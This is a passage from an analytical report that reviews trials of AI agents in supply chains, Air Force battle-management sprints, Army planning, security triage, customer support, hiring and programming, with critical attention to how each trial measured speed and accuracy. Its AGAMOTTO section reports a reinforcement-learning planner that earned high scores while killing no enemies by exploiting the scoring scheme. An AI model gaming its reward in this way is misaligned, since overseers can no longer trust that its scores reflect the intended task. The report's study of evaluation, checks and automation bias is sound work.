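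Even agents with low average costs were erratic. When Long and colleagues repeated a game with the same customer demand, the agents sometimes placed very different orders. The differences grew from the retailer up to the factory, and from early weeks to later ones. Spending more computing time on each decision, by sampling the same model several times and combining its answers, did not remove the problem. A fixed budget that blocked very large orders helped. Further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain helped more, but it requires access to the model's inner workings and a measure of those costs.

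None of this saving came from speed, because the agents and the students both made one decision per simulated week and waited equally long for deliveries. A real firm that let its agents reorder every hour would gain little if the goods still took two weeks to arrive.

### Teams of agents

Firms and headquarters may also hope to save time by dividing a job among several agents. Suppose one agent needs 10 minutes to research each of four companies. Four agents working in parallel would take 15 minutes instead of 40, including 5 minutes to combine their findings. If each step depends on the one before, as in most plans, the agents have to wait for one another and the extra ones save no time.

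*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Google and MIT, tested when such a division improves the work. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, giving each configuration the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that exchanged findings directly did 9.2 per cent better. On planning tasks in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. These figures measure success at the task, not elapsed time, so they show where an organisation can divide work safely but not how much time it would save.

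Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, because the effort of coordinating outweighed the possible gain. Tasks that required many software tools were also harder for teams, since each agent had a smaller share of the computing budget for using them.

Errors spread most when nobody checked them. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents working separately amplified individual mistakes 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work before combining it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked errors through a chain of agents by planting one false item in the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents adopted it. The number rose as each agent passed its work to the next. A coordinator can interrupt that spread, but all the work then has to pass through the coordinator, which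 can become a bottleneck like the human reviewer in the queueing model.

Kim and colleagues used their results to predict which arrangement would work best, and were right for 87 per cent of the configurations they had held back for testing. Their model was much worse at predicting how well an arrangement would perform, explaining only about 37 per cent of the variation. A firm could reasonably use the model to choose between a single agent and a team, but not to forecast the benefit.

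### What designers and players bring to a simulation

A simulation can establish a cause if its designers change one thing and hold the rest constant, as Shin and colleagues did with the waiting script. But it can't test the assumptions built into it. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), RAND researchers represented autonomous vehicles by changing the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game, so the vehicles' performance depended partly on the numbers the researchers chose.

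League and Dawson point out that hundreds of AI games can finish in hours, but every copy of a model has the same biases, so repetition gives a more precise answer that may still be wrong. In their Napoleonic war games, the AI player for France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history instead of reasoning about the current position. Human players are biased towards action instead, because they came to play. Comparing AI players with human ones can show where they differ, but there is almost no historical record of decisions at the highest levels of nuclear escalation to check either against.

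Simulated organisations are also much simpler than real ones. A beer supplier in the game must accept a bizarre order that a real supplier would probably call to check. Payne's leaders have no generals who might object and no staff who need an hour to carry out an instruction. Such people might slow an agent down, catch its errors or come to trust it too much, and researchers can find out which only by giving the software to working staffs.

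## Military trials against human staffs

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments that compared military staff who planned without AI to staff who used AI tools, or to the tools alone. It called each one a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For about two weeks in Las Vegas, developers built software next to the people who would use it. Each sprint covered one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight.

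The tools were decision-support systems, since they recommended actions and people made the decisions. Some may have contained agents, because Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes agents in the Air Force software on which developers built the first tools.

### DASH 1: working out what can be done

The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with an early step in planning. When something needs attention, such as an enemy unit or a friendly aircraft short of fuel, a battle manager must work out which actions are possible, permitted and worth taking. Four companies and one Air Force team wrote software to recommend such actions. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

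The official account, Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), reports that average decision time fell sevenfold once the crews had the software. The tools also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did without them, and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said machine errors were "on par with human error".

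The seven-fold gain is for people and software working together, while the counts of problems and solutions are for the software alone. Cannon didn't say whether the software made about as many errors as people or had about the same error rate. If he meant the rate, the software made about three times as many errors, because it gave about three times as many answers.

The crews always worked without the software first. By the second run they had practised in the simulator and helped the developers refine the tools, so part of the gain may come from experience. The second battle may also have been easier or harder than the first. The Air Force could have separated these effects by having half the crews start with the software and by swapping the order of the two battles.

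### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

The task in the second sprint, in the summer of 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this without help and then built their tools. In the final demonstrations, evaluators compared crews working alone with crews using the software on speed and on the number and quality of options.

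Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team behind the experiments, said people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster. That figure compares the time per course of action, which was about 320 seconds for people and about 0.8 seconds for the software.

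That ratio compares throughput. A commander waiting for a first set of options cares more about latency, which fell from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, a factor of 120. Other accounts give different figures. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports Claude's comparison as 10 seconds against 16 minutes, and DefenseScoop quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the project, as saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster.

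| What the figure compares | Calculation | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time per option | 320 seconds ÷ 0.8 seconds | 400 |
| Time to a set of options, at 8 seconds | 960 ÷ 8 | 120 |
| Time to a recommendation, at 10 seconds | 960 ÷ 10 | 96 |
| Ohlund's initial estimate | His own figure | 16 |

Ohlund's lower figure may be an average over all the tools, or it may include time people spent on each recommendation. A planner would estimate a headquarters' staffing needs very differently using 16 than using 400.

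The software also produced options far faster than people could read them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, a reviewer would need more than 50 hours to read one tool's output. The software would therefore have to discard or rank nearly all the solutions before a person saw them, and how well it did so would matter as much as its speed.

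The department and General Claude seem to disagree about the quality of the software's output. The department described its accuracy as "on par with human performance", while Claude said the courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports his example of a tool that ignores the weather when matching a weapon to a target, and so proposes an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks, and concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

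Both statements can be true if people made about as many mistakes as the software. The department gave no error rate for people in DASH 2, but in the next sprint fewer than half of the plans people made were valid, so matching a hurried crew may be a low standard. One tool in DASH 2 made valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time. The department said a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, which is encouraging for the developers but also means that one missing rule made at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations invalid.

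Checking can use up much of the time saved. The errors Claude described were subtle, and a reviewer needs to know the weapon well to spot them. Spending two minutes on each of ten options takes 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three options themselves. The reviewer can stop at the first option that works, but then the other nine add little.

### DASH 3: drafting a whole course of action

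The third sprint, in September 2025, required more complete plans. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, surveillance and attacks on air defences. Other problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted. American, Canadian and British operators took part, along with six companies and one military software team.

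The results looked much better than those of DASH 2. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software drafted courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The paper describes the tools as "up to 90% faster", though going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95 per cent.

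Most of the caveats come from Ohlund himself, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the best one after the test overstates how well the software performs. If seven tools were each right 80 per cent of the time and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, the best score would average about 91 per cent by luck alone. That much luck can't explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but the typical tool probably did worse than the best one, and the official account doesn't give the other tools' scores.

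People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, ranging from the commander's general aims to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The winning company's developers first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages so that their software could use them. The comparison of one minute with 19 excludes this work. In a war, staff would have to repeat some of it whenever intelligence arrived in an unfamiliar form.

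The operators worked in conditions that made them slower and less accurate than usual. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had an hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. Real performance data and command networks are secret, so everyone used unclassified substitutes, and the operators had to learn unfamiliar numbers. Ohlund said they forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it.

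The result still matters because real crises also present tired people with unfamiliar problems, and software that tracks 20 pages of constraints could help them a great deal. But the trial can't show how the tool would compare with an experienced staff working in its own field with its own data.

DASH 3 also barely tested the fault Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced events such as an airfield closure by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to avoid infrared weapons on cloudy days. Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant answers, but how reassuring that is depends on how many answers they checked. If they found none in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by a standard statistical rule.

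A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good starting point. A plan that counts as viable may still need a planner to finish it, and the 19-to-1 comparison doesn't include that time.

In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, so speeding up that step alone has a limited effect on the total time, as in the earlier bottleneck model. If each step took 19 minutes and they ran one after another, the plan would take 247 minutes. Cutting that one step to a minute would reduce the total to 229 minutes, a saving of 7 per cent. If the step instead took up half the total time, the same proportional speed-up would save 47 per cent. The published results give no times for the other 12 steps, so they don't show how much sooner an order would reach a pilot.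 Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

### Joining the steps together in 2026

The Air Force began to address this limit in May 2026 with a larger experiment called MASH (the M stands for "multi"). It joined the tasks from the three DASH events into one sequence: one tool recommended actions against a target, another matched weapons to those actions, and a third added the supporting forces. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each run combined tools from different developers and that government software passed data between them.

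Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. This five- or six-fold gain is far smaller than 400-fold, but the figure is probably more useful to a planner because it covers a longer stretch of work, including what the people do. However, it is one officer's recollection, and his team had a week's practice in between. Henley writes in the official account, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that the number and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week, but gives no error rates. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed.

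Error rates matter more when tools depend on one another. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. A person can check the work between steps, but this adds some delay.

A Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH in July 2026. This time the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the exercise, and software measured runs in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, officials say the approach can significantly speed up finding and striking targets, but the account contains no figures for speed or accuracy.

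In this evidence, allied forces mainly took part in or observed American trials. Canadians took part in DASH 1, and Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3, but the published results don't separate them from American operators. Four allied nations observed MASH.

As software takes over more steps, the Air Force expects people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who receives the computer's ranked recommendations and makes the final decisions. The Air Force's use of these terms can mislead, because by the usual definition that person is still in the loop, though she has done less of the reasoning.

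### The staff-college trial

Ground forces plan more slowly and produce more documents, so there is more work for language models to do. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, students tested AI agents on mission analysis, the stage when a staff works out what its orders require, what forces it has and what the enemy may do. Fourteen students did the analysis in the usual way, with minimal AI support, while two others built agents on a Palantir software platform and produced a parallel briefing.

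*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) sets out the hypotheses that AI could produce work comparable in quality to a human staff's and that specialised agents could fill gaps in a staff's expertise. One agent read the orders and Army manuals and listed tasks, constraints and risks. A second handled intelligence about the enemy and terrain. A third combined their work into a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth made the slides.

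The human staff of 14 needed about five hours, although the times listed for analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to five and a half. The pair of students with AI agents needed two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. That is about 70 person-hours for the staff and 4 for the pair. But no pair did the job without AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the software from the time that 14 people spend coordinating.

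The faster briefing was also incomplete. Weist and Kepley rated it 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on graphics. The intelligence section scored only 30 per cent, because the agent described terrain and enemy positions accurately but couldn't draw the maps. Risk assessments were missing too, which Weist and Kepley traced to gaps in the agents' instructions. The slide-making agent had no access to the original orders, so it couldn't restore what the others had left out. Three more hours of human work on the maps and risk assessments would have eliminated the time saving.

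Weist and Kepley found the AI's problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'. They considered the first hypothesis partly confirmed, and the second confirmed for intelligence, except for the graphics. However, their scale defined 100 per cent as an exact match with the human products, so an analysis would lose marks for improving on the students' work but not for repeating their mistakes. Weist and Kepley don't say who did the scoring. Each side had only one team, so a different group of students might have changed the result.

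### AGAMOTTO: fast enough, but not good enough

A squad or platoon leader has no large staff and may have only a few hours to plan. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army prototype meant to help such leaders by simulating their plans and suggesting better ones. The prototype copies the mission into a combat simulator from the mapping software that troops already carry. In its first mode, which worked in early tests, the leader watches a simulated squad follow the planned route.

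In the second mode, the software finds its own course of action by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and learns from a score. Corbett gave it two squads of about ten soldiers each in a digital copy of a training village in California, and told one to destroy the other. He set a six-hour limit, which he considers typical of the planning time available at this level. Early attempts ran for more than eight hours. With the simulation running at 50 times normal speed, five versions finished in 2.6 to 3.8 hours.

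None of the five met the mission's standard for success. Four killed no enemies, yet three of those four earned high scores. The scoring scheme also gave the squad a small reward each time it moved closer to the enemy, which was the only listed event that could earn points without kills. The program had learned to raise its score without doing what the leader wanted. Corbett attributes this to the program settling too early on a mediocre strategy.

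He proposes to start the search from the leader's own plan instead of from random movement, but hasn't yet tested this. He also plans a study with people to measure whether the tool saves leaders time or effort. So far, AGAMOTTO has met its deadline but hasn't produced a plan worth following. The simulation also doesn't let soldiers take cover inside buildings or call for artillery.

### What a sound trial would measure

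The public accounts of all these trials omit basic information. Those for DASH omit the number of operators who took part and the number of plans scored, and they don't mention hiding from evaluators which plans came from software. Evaluators who know a plan's source may be kinder to a tool their own organisation is developing, or harder on it. The public figures come mostly from press releases and interviews, which often call them initial results. Outside researchers can't recalculate them without the underlying data.

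The lack of a reacting enemy is a more serious limit, because the theoretical case for speed depends on an enemy who reacts. In the published DASH scores, a plan is viable if it could work within constraints such as fuel and available forces. The scores don't measure what happens after an opponent sees the first move and changes position. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that an enemy could feed the software decoys and false signals, and a headquarters with too few analysts would then efficiently process corrupted information. It proposes turning one real headquarters into a test site for different combinations of staff and AI.

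Richard and colleagues list eight criteria for effective command, which could guide such a test. The measures beside them here are illustrations.

| Criterion | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Information quality | Compare the system's picture with the true positions in the simulation |
| Situational awareness | Pause the exercise and ask the commander where forces are |
| Understanding | Ask what the enemy's latest move means for the plan |
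| Shared awareness | Put the same questions to other units and to the next shift |
| Decision quality | Play the chosen plan against a live opponent |
| Decision timeliness | Record whether the order arrives before it is too late |
| Synchronisation | Check whether units act in the right order and at the right time |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | Plant errors and count how many the operators catch |

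The DASH sprints measured speed and one part of decision quality. Their measure of speed differs from timeliness, which is whether a decision comes within the time required. If the aircraft can't leave for an hour, a plan that takes ten seconds is no more timely than one that takes ten minutes.

Richard and colleagues also want testers to examine an agent's whole sequence of steps, not just its final answer. An agent might recommend the right weapon after consulting an outdated list, but the same mistake would lead to a wrong choice the next day. Testers can find that fault before it does harm if they record which sources the agent queried, which tools it used and what it passed to other agents.

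Trials also need to run the same problem many times, because each step an agent takes affects the next and small differences can grow into quite different plans. A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a tool's failures are predictable. A tool that gets 95 per cent of its answers right may fail every time on one kind of problem, in which case commanders can learn not to use it there. Or it may fail unpredictably on any problem, and then someone has to check every answer.

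Even a good trial would support only a narrow claim, for example that a particular tool helps trained crews choose weapons against fixed targets in clear weather. Richard and colleagues think testers can defend such narrow claims if test methods mature, but not a general claim that an agent is safe or effective in command. They base this on 26 mostly official documents and about a dozen interviews, not on tests of agents, and they acknowledge that secret programmes may already do some of what they recommend.

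## Controlled trials in companies and professional work

Trials in companies often report how many people took part, how researchers assigned them to groups and how many answers were wrong. These details are missing from public accounts of the military sprints. Some company trials have a different weakness because the software's maker also ran the test.

### Access policies: faster and more accurate

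A conditional access policy sets who may sign in to an organisation's systems and under what conditions. A badly written one can lock out staff or let in an intruder. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), who all work for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that examines these policies and suggests changes.

In one trial, 162 freelancers with experience of managing user identities worked in a simulated small organisation, and 79 of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI agent's suggestions. All participants could use web searches and other AI tools, and could earn a bonus for combined speed and accuracy. Each task had a maximum score of 1.

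| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two overlapping policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find missing security policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan the staged rollout of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Bring new users under the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
| All four | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

The total score was 48 per cent higher with the agent. Accuracy rose by the smallest percentage on the rollout plan, 18 per cent, but a language model graded that task on a different scale. Relative to the spread of scores, accuracy improved least on merging policies, perhaps because the simulated organisation had so few policies that people could spot the overlap without help. The agent improved accuracy most on finding missing policies, but it also saved the least time on that task. People with the agent still scored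 only 0.46 there, on a measure that combines the share of reported gaps that were real with the share of real gaps that people found.

The 43 per cent figure is an estimate that adjusts for accuracy. People took about 62 minutes in total without the agent and about 40 with it, a difference of 35 per cent. Because the unaided group was also less accurate, Bono and colleagues estimated how long it would have needed to match the other group's accuracy, which works out at about 71 minutes. They assumed that unaided people would improve with extra time at the rate suggested by comparing slower and faster participants. That assumption is uncertain, because someone who can't tell which policies are missing may not find out by looking for longer.

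The trial also covered only the four tasks Microsoft had designed the agent to do. It didn't measure whether administrators came to rely on the agent too much, and because the organisation was simulated, a bad policy couldn't lock anyone out.

### Suspicious email: fewer cases to read

An agent can also save time by removing cases from a person's queue. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested another Microsoft agent, which sorts emails that employees report as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money). He randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked unaided. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. The third received the emails in that same order without knowing that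 an agent had sorted them.

Bono reports that analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as unaided analysts. That figure comes from a calculation in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts read only the rest. Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to that arrangement. Across the whole queue, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts averaged 50.5 seconds per email and unaided analysts averaged 56.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

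The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, because it made none on the 93 emails from which he drew the queues. Only 11 of those were malicious, and an agent that misses 24 per cent of malicious emails on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all 11. Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples put the agent's accuracy at about 80 per cent. At that accuracy, the gain falls to 5 times if 12 per cent of emails are malicious and to 3.1 times if 20 per cent are.

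Analysts working with an 80 per cent accurate agent would raise far fewer false alarms. Of the emails they reported as malicious, 88 per cent would really be malicious, compared with 42 per cent for unaided analysts. However, they would find 70 per cent of the malicious emails, compared with 79 per cent for analysts alone. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, they would miss about 10 more attacks in a batch of 1,000 emails with 118 malicious ones.

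Bono also planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts to see whether analysts would notice them. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for unaided analysts. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, or to miss what it fails to flag. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, seeing its verdict made no clear difference.

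Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. But they still caught 54 per cent of the planted misses. At that rate, if an agent missed 20 out of 100 malicious emails, analysts who read everything would catch about 11 of the 20. Whether that justifies reading hundreds of harmless emails depends on how much damage one successful attack does.

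Accuracy is harder to establish once analysts use such a tool on real alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working security operations center. Analysts chose which alerts to bring to it, and its developers replaced the underlying model partway through. The analysts' tickets show how they used the companion, but they couldn't independently judge its accuracy because its reasoning had influenced them.

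### Customer chats: quicker, with the same problems coming back

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment from early 2024 with support workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Two of the six researchers work for the company. The researchers randomly gave some workers an assistant that, at the start of each chat, drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Workers could use, change or ignore the draft, so the assistant was a decision-support system, not an agent.

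Workers with the assistant identified problems sooner and finished chats faster, and customers gave them higher ratings. But the assistant had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, which a firm that measured only chat length and ratings would have missed.

The assistant also changed the conversation after its part had ended. Workers replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, while customers sent shorter messages and fewer pictures. This saves customers effort, though fewer pictures could mean less evidence about what went wrong.

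The best workers did not share in the average gain. Those with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment gained most. The top fifth received lower ratings with the assistant than similar workers did without it, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. Alibaba's workers handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that had been working well. They doubt that the top performers trusted it too much, since those workers used it less than others did and were more sceptical of it.

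An earlier study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which Ni and colleagues discuss, also found larger gains for less-skilled workers. A GPT-based assistant helped support staff resolve more technical problems per hour, with no change in average quality.

### Job interviews: an earlier start and a later offer

Of the field experiments, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) follows a decision furthest. It studies hiring at a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent asked questions by telephone and tailored its follow-ups to the answers. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided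 whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to the agent, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human interviewer, or about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants assigned to the agent were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. More offers would produce more hires even if the applicants were no better, but among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the agent were still 6 per cent more likely to be employed after a month. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired didn't decline.

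The hiring process seems to have slowed. Jabarian and Henkel timed each stage for remote applicants who later started a job.

| Median time in days | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Application to interview | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Interview to offer decision | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| Offer decision to first day at work | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Whole process | 22.0 | 19.0 |

The medians of separate stages need not add up to the median of the whole process. The three-day difference in the whole process is borderline statistically significant, but the delay before the offer decision is clearer. Jabarian and Henkel attribute that delay to recruiters taking longer to review interviews they had not conducted. The agent's interviews typically lasted under ten minutes, so listening to one can't account for a four-day delay, and most of that time was presumably spent waiting for a recruiter. The company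 also sent three times as many applicants to the agent as to human interviewers, which may have lengthened the queue.

Jabarian and Henkel think the agent got better results because it collected more useful information, as its interviews covered more topics and varied less from one applicant to the next. The improvement didn't come from a faster cycle. Among the company's recruiters who were surveyed, 61 per cent had predicted that the agent's interviews would be worse. The agent also had failures that a person would not have had: 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent of interviews had technical problems.

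The recruitment company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports his caution that current voice agents probably suit high-volume, structured roles best. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent interview can reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job. This matters less for call-centre staff, who need to speak well for much of their work, than for engineers. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that AI interview reports may be especially informative for early-career technical jobs because applicants' résumés reveal relatively little.

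### Programmers who felt faster

Programming involves many small decisions about what to change and whether a change is safe. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trial studied 16 developers on projects where they had worked for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading tools between February and June 2025.

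Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

The evidence for the slowdown comes from times the same developers recorded for each task, supported by screen recordings. People can therefore record their hours fairly well and still misjudge how much a tool helped, because they don't see how long the same task would have taken without it. This is a reason to be careful with the officer's recollection that a planning tool made his team five or six times faster in the MASH exercise, although people are less likely to mistakenly perceive such a large gain than a small one.

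The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and correcting its output. They also had knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked, such as unwritten conventions. The extra time did not clearly improve quality, since the submitted code looked similar with and without AI.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR has since found signs of a speed-up. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range of uncertainty from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

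METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it helped most. Some also ran an agent on one task while they worked on another. They might complete more tasks in a day this way even if no single task finished sooner, and a trial that times one task at a time would not measure that gain.

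In a later METR study, experienced maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected about half of the code that had passed automated tests. The maintainers also approved only 68 per cent of human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and METR adjusted for this. A trial that counts passed tests can therefore overstate how much finished work an agent has done.

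The other study is an investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that AI capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This suggests that agents have become far more useful to programmers and researchers since the first trial. But METR inferred their effect from the progress of the whole company, with no comparison group working without AI.

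### Easy checks and familiar systems

In these trials, people were both faster and more accurate when checking the AI's suggestion was easier than finding the answer themselves. If an agent names two policies that overlap, an administrator can read both and see whether they do. An email that the agent has cleared is harder to check, because an analyst has to repeat the investigation to find out whether the agent missed something. Analysts who skip that work save time but run a higher risk of missing attacks. Programmers in early 2025 fared worst because they often spent time checking suggestions and then rejected them.

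Years of experience don't reliably predict who will benefit. The best support workers at Alibaba did worse with AI, and METR's experienced developers slowed down. But the access-policy trial found large gains, and 129 of its 162 administrators had more than three years' experience. Familiarity with the particular system may matter more. The administrators had never seen the simulated organisation, while the developers knew their projects well and slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. So a firm that tests an agent on new staff may overestimate how much it will help people who have been there for years.

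Senior staff can also have less practice at a task than junior staff. In the phishing trial, analysts with at most a year's experience found 8 or 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more senior analysts. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their day sorting reported emails.

### From one task to the whole cycle

A firm can't apply the 43 per cent saving from the access-policy trial to the time it takes to change a policy. With the agent, people drafted a rollout plan in about 11 minutes instead of 16. But the plan introduces the policy in five stages, starting with a small group, so that administrators can catch problems before extending it. If each stage lasted a week, saving five minutes would make no noticeable difference to the total. The plans made with the agent were also better, which could matter a great deal if it prevented a failure that sent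 the rollout back to the first stage.

Reordering a queue can save more time than working faster. Suppose an analyst takes a minute to judge each of 25 emails. In a random order, a malicious email is judged after 13 minutes on average. If an AI agent puts five suspicious emails first, those five are judged after 3 minutes on average, although the analyst works no faster. A malicious email that the agent wrongly classifies as harmless moves back in the queue and is judged after about 15.5 minutes on average.

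Most of the trials stopped before approval, execution or the final result. The hiring experiment covered those later stages. The agent brought the interview forward by a few hours, but the offer came days later. Data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub show a similar pattern. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that with agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741 per cent but releases rose by only 20 per cent. To find out whether an agent has shortened its decisions, a company would need to randomise whole cases and time each one from the first request to the result, including the hours when nobody is working on it.

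## Experiments on human review under time pressure

In the hiring experiment, job offers waited days for recruiters to review short interviews. Giving reviewers less time for each case can shorten such a wait, and at first it seems to have no downside.

One American unit has adopted a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, a 20-person team could spend 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision if everyone reviewed decisions full time. If only four of them review decisions while the rest collect intelligence and talk to other units, each decision gets about 14 seconds. Both figures assume that nobody takes a break or asks a colleague for a second opinion.

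### How speed weakens review

A reviewer with 72 seconds might compare the image of a vehicle with data from a second sensor, look for civilians nearby and read the software's reasons for recommending a strike. If she has only 14 seconds, she can read the recommendation and glance at the image. She will probably drop the comparison with the second sensor first, because it takes longest and usually confirms the recommendation.

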